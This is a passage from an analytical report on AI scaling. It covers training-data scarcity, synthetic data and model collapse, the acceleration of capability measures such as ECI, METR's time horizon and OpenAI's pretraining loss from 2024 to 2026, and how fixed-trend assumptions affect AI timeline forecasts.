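Those models used ordinary training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked what developers should do if compute were plentiful but text were scarce. With only 200 million tokens, repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made the loss worse because the model began to memorise the text. They prevented this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual, then trained several models and averaged their predictions. By extrapolation, they estimated that with unlimited compute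 the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the loss of this combination. If that saving holds for training sets 100,000 times larger, it would delay the crossing by two years at growth of 2.24-fold a year.

Developers who disclose their methods have made little use of repeated data. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.5 trillion tokens, of which 2 trillion came from two passes over a carefully selected trillion. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 for one and a half passes over its text. Most of the gain from repetition that Muennighoff and colleagues measured is therefore still available to these developers.

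Developers can also use more compute without more text by training a larger model on the same amount. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could provide the equivalent of two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains ran out. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would last almost three years.

### Text written by models

OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is 36.5 trillion a year, close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. If model-generated text could replace human writing as training data, there would be no shortage.

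The risk is usually called model collapse. Rare phrases and facts appear less often in samples of a model's output than in human writing, and some may not appear at all. A model trained on those samples then produces them even less often. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models got worse with each generation, but only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text at each step.

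How developers combine the two kinds of text turns out to matter a great deal. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple linear model, where the mathematics can be solved exactly, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the original error. With accumulation it is multiplied by:

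1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations, replacement multiplies the error by 10 and accumulation multiplies it by 1.55. With accumulation, that factor never exceeds 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

The web is closer to accumulation, because old pages remain available. But new pages are less useful than they were. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites Pew research that found traces of AI writing on over a third of the pages put online after ChatGPT came out. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data.

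Meanwhile, developers deliberately generate text for training. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and its *Trinity Large* announcement says that its data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. For one of its Nemotron models, Nvidia used another model to rewrite good web pages in five ways, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens.

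These models work well, so a large share of synthetic text doesn't necessarily ruin a model, contrary to the strong version of the collapse argument. But rewriting a page five times adds no facts beyond those on the page and those the rewriting model had already learned. It resembles repetition with more varied wording, and nobody has published a formula for how quickly its value declines. Synthetic text can add something new where a computer can check it, as with mathematical proofs and programs. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered its usefulness elsewhere unproven.

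### Images, private messages and paid writers

Other existing data, such as images, would help less than its volume suggests. The 2022 study's central estimate was that there were 4.4 trillion images online. At about 30 tokens each, the figure the 2024 study uses, they would supply 130 trillion tokens. That would delay the crossing by about five months, even if image tokens were as useful as text tokens for training a language model. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, in addition to the text used to train its predecessor. But Moonshot wanted a model that could process images, so its use of them doesn't show that images can replace text.

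Private messages and closed social media platforms hold far more text, perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding it would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. Using it would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company controls all of it.

Paying people to write cannot supply general training text at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised material, however, is a growing business. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells expert-designed training data, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year and reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion. In one project, cancer specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and checked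 the results against 3,200 records labelled by hand. Software applied the rules to the remaining records.

### Tasks in place of text

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model can attempt one task many times. The amount of training therefore no longer depends on how much people have written. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created 51 million temporary computers from 1.5 million software templates to train and test Kimi K3. Microsoft AI (2026) reports long, steady improvement from reinforcement learning in MAI-Thinking-1, a model it trained without copying the outputs of other companies' models.

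Reinforcement learning is the most important way round the limit so far, because it has taken over much of the growth in training compute. But it needs difficult tasks, and good ones were scarce, so Meituan built a system to generate them, according to its *LongCat Flash Chat* page. Developers also still need pretraining text, because a model can only be trained this way once it is able to succeed at some of the tasks.

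### Shrinking access to the web

Companies do not always have permission to use the text that exists. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites that supply common training collections. Many had changed their robots.txt files, which specify the pages that automated visitors may copy. Within a year, about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used collection, had become fully off limits, as had at least 28% of those from the best-maintained and most important sources. Restrictions in websites' terms of service covered 45% of C4.

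Losses of this size would barely move the forecast if only volume mattered. Removing 5% of the stock brings the crossing forward by about three weeks, and removing 45% brings it forward by nine months. The 28% is more serious, because those sites provide the text that developers most want and the news and discussion that keep a model up to date. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so developers have lost less text than the measured restrictions cover.

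Enforcement has since become stricter. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge for access. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 pirated books. A typical book is about 100,000 tokens, so the settlement works out to about 3 cents a token, or $30 billion for a trillion tokens. That is compensation for piracy, not a market price, but it shows why developers prefer text they can copy freely.

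AI may also be reducing the supply of new text. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts assumed that people would keep adding text at about the old rate. Some languages have much less text to start with. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) describes a government plan to build national training collections by 2028.

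### The claim that data had peaked

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told an AI conference that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He called data the fossil fuel of AI. He argued that compute would keep growing through better chips and larger data centres, but that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. A month later, Elon Musk said that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training during 2024.

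Taken literally, this was premature. A month before Sutskever's talk, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the largest disclosed training total for a language model at about 23 trillion tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). That was less than a tenth of the estimated stock, and within five months Meta and Alibaba had disclosed totals more than 50% higher.

The claim is more plausible if it refers to good text that developers have not yet used. The figure of 300 trillion tokens includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so the unique text is perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens. A training set of 35 trillion is already between a quarter and three-fifths of that, and developers presumably took the best pages first. The plateau in disclosed totals since April 2025 is also consistent with the claim.

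Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind disputed Sutskever's wider conclusion that pretraining would end. In November 2025 he credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to better pretraining and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He was promoting his own company's model and didn't say how much data it was trained on. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, so at least two companies have kept improving pretraining. Sutskever had named synthetic data, agents and more computation at the time of use as possible successors to pretraining, so he had not predicted an end to progress.

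### Failed, avoided or undecided

The 2022 forecast was accurate by its own definition of the data supply. Nine trillion words are about 11 trillion tokens, and Databricks released a model trained on 12 trillion in March 2024, within months of the predicted median. Passing that threshold had little effect because the definition was wrong. Developers had learned to find more good text on the web, and they had not used up the world's books and papers. Anyone who had relied on the forecast to plan for a slowdown in 2024 or 2025 would have been misled, even though the predicted date was correct.

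The 2024 forecast is harder to judge, since its period runs to 2032. It could turn out wrong because the stock was larger than estimated, because developers responded to scarcity, or because they stopped wanting larger training sets for unrelated reasons. Total token counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but three other kinds of data could:

- The number of unique, human-written tokens in each training set. If it keeps rising, text is not yet scarce. If it levels off while repeated and synthetic text grows, developers are working around a limit.
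- Experiments that hold compute fixed and replace repeated or synthetic text with fresh human text of the same quality. A large improvement would mean that the substitutes are inferior and the shortage is real.
- The price of ordinary text. Companies already pay heavily for expert material, but a general shortage should make them pay for plain web pages too.

The public evidence on these points is thin and mixed. Trinity Large and Phi-4 were trained heavily on synthetic text, but their developers may have preferred it because it was better, not because they had run out of other text. Between Qwen3 and LongCat-2.0, the number of parameters used per token more than doubled while the number of training tokens stayed about the same. Developers short of text would put their extra compute into larger models, but so would developers whose earlier models were too small.

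Even after the plateau, training sets could still use up the stock on schedule, by the end of 2032. From 35 trillion tokens in June 2026, they would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year, well below the 2.4-fold rate that held until 2025.

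## Measures of capability that sped up, 2024 to 2026

By mid-2026, disclosed training sets had stopped growing and the most expensive publicly known training run was a year old, but AI models were improving faster than before. Progress sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon during 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026. A forecast based on the earlier rates would have been far too low.

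### Three measures and their breaks

ECI uses the method by which Ho and colleagues merged many benchmarks into one score. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, chosen so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

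Models that answer without reasoning at length gained about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a 90% speed-up starting in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Only a few models set a new record each year, so the estimated date of a speed-up can easily be wrong by several months.

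METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later fits put the doubling time at four months or less. The estimated horizons are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.3 months between the last two.

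The horizon has since become difficult to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the time horizon alongside METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

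OpenAI's loss series covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to it. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell between 2022 and the break.

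Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pretraining still works. The series supports this for 2026, but it suggests something close to a plateau in the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which had about as low a loss as GPT-5.5 did a year or so later.

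### Telling a break from scatter

A forecaster who measures a rate over a short period can get almost any answer. One can see this in Epoch AI's scores by drawing a line between two record-setting models and extending it to November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

| Date of forecast | Rate measured since | Points a year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 129 | 25 too low |
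| May 2024 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 6.2 | 142 | 12 too low |
| December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 22 | 162 | 8 too high |
| December 2024 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 8.6 | 150 | 4 too low |

The first forecaster would have seen stagnation, because GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for even a third as long. The third would have noticed that reasoning models had arrived but mistaken a one-off jump for a new rate. The fourth used the whole record, ignored the break and came closest. Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts, since Epoch AI calculated the scores later, and the early scores are uncertain (GPT-4's 126 has an interval from 115 to 133). But the pattern matches the hindcasts on older technologies, in which longer records usually gave better forecasts.

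The problem is worse when the researcher also chooses the break date from the data. Imagine 13 models that scatter randomly around a line, nine of them released six months apart and the last four released two months apart. The standard error of a fitted slope is:

s / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

Here s is the typical scatter and t is each release date in years. The result is s/3.9 for the first nine models and s/0.37 for the last four, so the recent slope is about ten times less certain. Trying several break dates adds to the risk of error, because ten tries, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could give up to a 40% chance of finding at least one break that isn't there.

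Testing on held-out data gives some protection. In its April 2026 hindcasts of capability growth, Epoch AI first fitted the candidate curves to ECI results up to June 2024, and it ranked them mainly by their errors over the next six months. The candidates included:

- a single straight line, a + bt
- a line with one bend, if the data justified the extra parameters
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
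- curves that steepen steadily, such as a quadratic or an exponential
- a hyperbola, a + b/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T

Epoch AI also removed observations one at a time to see whether the winner changed. In one version, it filled in the days between releases so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures had sped up: ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For these three, separate lines fit the data best, with a jump between them as well as a change of slope.

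The winning statistical model has an advantage over an ordinary fitted break, because Epoch AI sorted the AI models by how they work instead of searching the scores for the best date. But companies started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the test cannot separate their effects. Nobody could have run the test in June 2024 either, because there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

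OpenAI's loss series has not had a comparable test. Only a minority of the 13 models came after February 2026, and that date came from the fit itself. If models typically scatter by 0.02 around their trend, four models spaced two months apart would put a standard error of about 0.05 on the recent slope of 0.156. A slope that high is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The speed-up ratio is even less certain, because its denominator, the earlier slope, is close to zero. Raising that slope from 0.022 to 0.039 would cut the ratio from seven to four. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

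### Lower loss and lower scores

Techkoll reports that METR researchers looked for a speed-up in February 2026 and found none in either ECI or MCI. If a given fall in loss always brought the same gain in capability, ECI should have sped up then too. The reverse happened in 2024, when ECI sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

Kaplan cites three Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic that had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of ECI. These are probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI scores at 130, 134 and 142. If so, Anthropic gained at least 10 points in eight months without a noticeably better pretrained model. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains like this with almost no change in loss.

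The gap is even larger among OpenAI's models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 147 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order.

Loss is more informative about models that differ mainly in pretraining. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 8 points, and neither was a reasoning model. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025.

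METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so better use of that output raises scores even when loss stays level. On this account, OpenAI's gains came mainly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the total grew at a fairly steady rate. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the pair of GPT-4o and o3 well. Another explanation that would also fit is that the latest falls in loss have not yet much improved the skills that benchmarks test.

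If METR is right, forecasters are safer extrapolating the combined index than either part. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's flat loss curve in 2025 would have missed both the progress from reasoning and the renewed progress from pretraining.

### AI research done by AI

The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic with access to internal evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

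Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them.

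The published part includes a chart of Anthropic's models on the company's version of ECI, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026) redrew it with different subsets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of LessWrong comments. The points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model than its earlier Opus line, followed by growth at 1.63 times the previous rate. A jump with no change in slope fits badly, as METR had already argued. The 1.63 figure lies within METR's interval, so the two readings are compatible, but they imply different forecasts because a jump from using a larger model does not repeat every year.

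The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the work. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because the estimate is two and its interval starts at 1.3.

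In Greenblatt's equation for research progress, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. To double the rate of progress through labour alone, AI would have to raise effective research labour by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Fourfold growth in research compute would raise the rate by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, with no help from AI. If Anthropic's research compute grew that much, it could explain nearly all of a doubling. But Anthropic's research compute was also growing before October 2025, and that growth helped sustain the earlier rate of progress.

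*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Some of the recent speed-up, such as the gain from reinforcement learning, came because progress became easier, not because effort increased. That weakens the case that AI labour caused the acceleration, but it also means that each unit of effort produced more progress than Davidson had expected, which strengthens the third step. Sceptics who doubt that AI is doing much of the research therefore have to accept that research has become more productive for some other reason. Neither explanation supports a return to the old rate as the default forecast.

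### Delayed work and late arrivals

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's kink, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the improvements from that period then arrived together. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The models behind the lowest points on the chart came five or six months later. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems and then do one or more larger runs with computing power it already had. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

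If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either slope. The loss fell by about 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and late 2026, or roughly 0.045 a year, which is twice the rate before the break and less than a third of the rate since. On this explanation, the fall should slow to closer to 0.045 a year in 2027, once the backlog is used up. If AI is instead doing more and more of the research, the fall should continue at 0.156 a year or steepen.

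Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different text, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but the loss values can't. Anthropic had no long pause in pretraining, so its weaker speedup is consistent with gw's explanation. But its curve still shows some speedup, so a backlog at OpenAI is probably not the full explanation.

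The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a related argument about ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, by separating the frontier by company. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and no such change is visible in Anthropic's models until late 2025. Each company's rate roughly doubled once. The frontier's rate did not double twice, as it might have if a second cause had been added to the first. Both speed-ups could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later, although people attributed the 2024 one to reasoning models and the 2025 one to AI agents helping with research.

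Epoch AI's scores count against that reading. Anthropic's best model went from 130 in June 2024 to 146 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. OpenAI's best reasoning models improved at almost the same rate, from 136 in September 2024 to 152 in December 2025. Anthropic was therefore already improving about as fast before its break as OpenAI was after its own. The Sonnet models also suggest that by early 2025 Anthropic was getting large gains from post-training. A second doubling from there looks like something new, though Anthropic may have improved quickly in 2024 partly because it was catching up, and single scores are noisy.

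### Faults in the measures

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. The data is also all code from one company, so training on more code of that kind could lower the loss without a matching improvement elsewhere.

OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also have distorted the early part of the curve. The larger set includes longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss would look worse than it should if OpenAI did not correct for the change. The line before 2026 would then be too flat and the break too large. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

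The time horizon has a different weakness, which is METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

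Between GPT-4 and o1, in 2023 and 2024, the best models crossed the easy stretch of tasks, where each doubling of the time horizon took less improvement. Some of the apparent acceleration in those years could therefore come from the tasks. The growth since then could not, because each doubling has required more improvement. The speed-up after o1 is larger when measured by task difficulty than by time horizon.

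Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 28. But an error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't change the trend's slope on a logarithmic chart, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

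ECI has no natural unit. A trend on the index is straight partly because of the formula that defines it, and a different formula could stretch or compress the top of the scale. Both ECI and the time horizon also depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Still, o3 differs from GPT-4.5 whatever the units, and no choice of scale would make the models of 2025 look like a year of ordinary improvement on GPT-4.

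### How far off the old lines were

The table compares what each old rate implied with what happened. The ECI row assumes the measured 14 points a year, and the loss row assumes METR's fitted slope.

| Measure | Old rate | Forecast | Outcome | Time the old rate would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2024 to September 2026 | 6 points a year | up 12 points | up 28 points | 4.7 years instead of 2 |
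| Time horizon, February 2025 to February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months from 50 minutes | 2.7 hours | 12 hours | 27 months instead of 12 |
| OpenAI's loss, February to November 2026 | 0.022 a year | down 0.017 | down 0.12 | 5.3 years instead of 9 months |

These errors grew at very different speeds. The forecast that the time horizon would double every seven months still looked reasonable in late 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each arrived one to three months ahead of METR's line. A three-month lead means the forecast task length was about a quarter too short, which is well within the uncertainty of any single horizon estimate. A few months later the forecast was too low by a factor of more than four. Even a four-month doubling from the same starting point would have given only 6.7 hours.

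In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's time-horizon data did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. A logistic curve reaches that point at half its final height, so if the fit describes the horizon itself, the horizon could at most double from there. But it had already quadrupled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

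Ge and colleagues also proposed a more plausible model, in which base ability and reasoning improve at separate rates, and argued that it too implied a slowdown soon. The disagreement between loss and ECI confirms that separating the two was sensible. But they assumed that neither would speed up again, and OpenAI's pretraining sped up that same month.

Future forecasts of the time horizon will be harder to score. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, or 68 hours if it doubled every four. Distinguishing between these two rates requires many tasks that each take a skilled person several days, and enough people willing to attempt them.

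## Forecasts and rules built on fixed trends

Forecasts of advanced AI usually combine several trends, so an error in one rate moves every date that depends on it. Forecasters often combine trends into a single measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A model trained with twice the compute and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

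Suppose a forecaster expects some capability to arrive after a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is four orders of magnitude (OOMs). The wait is:

years = 4 / (OOMs a year from compute + OOMs a year from efficiency)

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, that is 4 / (0.70 + 0.48), or 3.4 years.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Combined | Years to 10,000-fold | Date, starting in December 2026 |
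|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 2.7 | August 2029 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 3.4 | Spring 2030 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 4.6 | Mid-2031 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 4 times | 6.6 | Mid-2033 |

The compute rates are Epoch AI's published estimates for frontier language models and for the chips sold each quarter. The efficiency rates are among the published central estimates for training methods.

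The slowest combination takes about 2.5 times as long as the fastest, whatever the target. A tenfold gain takes between 8 and 20 months, a difference many plans could allow for, while a gain of twelve orders of magnitude takes between 8 and 20 years.

The table also assumes that the two rates are independent, although researchers need compute to find better methods. If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency growth, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by the same proportion, efficiency would grow only 1.9-fold a year. The 10,000-fold gain would then take 6.0 years rather than 4.6.

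### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computation done by a human brain, or by all animal brains over evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). Cotra then weighted these estimates and calculated when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the training affordable. The median date was about 2050.

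It is too early to score that date, but the assumed rates are easier to check.

| Input | Assumption in 2020 | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years (1.32 times a year) | 1.32 times a year for chips released from 2006 to 2021, and 1.49 since 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years (1.26 to 1.41 times a year) | Central estimates from 1.6 to about 60 times a year |
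| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every 2 years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output | About $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025 |

The hardware assumption was very accurate. The spending assumption for 2025 was about twice the actual figure, but effective compute doubles in only a few months. The algorithm assumption was much too low by most estimates.

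Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they could at a narrow test such as image recognition. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

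In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blames this input for most of the error. He puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7 times a year, combining growth of 3.6 times in compute and 3.0 times in algorithmic efficiency. With Cotra's algorithm rate of about 1.3, the total would be 4.7. He describes the model as having about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, which takes 12 years at the actual rate and 18 at the lower one. He also reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a successor model by Tom Davidson, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

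But the figure of 3.0 is disputed. Gundlach's study of small models found a gain of 1.6 times a year with the training text held constant, which would make Cotra only slightly too pessimistic. The higher figure probably suits Cotra's purpose better, because a forecast of what AI will be able to do needs to include gains from better data and reinforcement learning.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The median was about 2040, ten years earlier than in the original report. The main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. Corrected growth rates were not a main reason, so a forecast can move by a decade even when its fixed inputs barely change.

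A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that one wrong parameter explains Cotra's original date. The commenter suggests that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to change other parameters so that the answer still sounded reasonable. No direct evidence supports this, but it is a risk in any model whose builder can see the answer while choosing the inputs.

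### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It now maintains a model that forecasts when AI will take over AI research. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

The model takes the growth of the leading company's computing power and human workforce as given. Both follow paths the forecasters set in advance, with growth slowing in later years. The model then calculates software progress from coding labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. As AI improves, it does more of the coding and later chooses more of the experiments, which speeds up further improvement.

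The original version also needed a link between effective compute and the Automated Coder, so the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They assumed that each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the one before, making growth faster than exponential. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo reports that assuming ordinary exponential growth instead delays the milestone by five years, to 2034.

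That 2025 revision also changed the group's earlier forecasts. With one forecaster's median settings, the date for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The five years came from these changes:

- about two years from a smaller speed-up from early AI automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug
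- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting experiment compute as an input to progress
- about one year from other parameters, mostly those that govern the time horizon

About a fifth of the change came from the trends taken as given, and the rest came from the parts the forecasters had tried to model or estimate.

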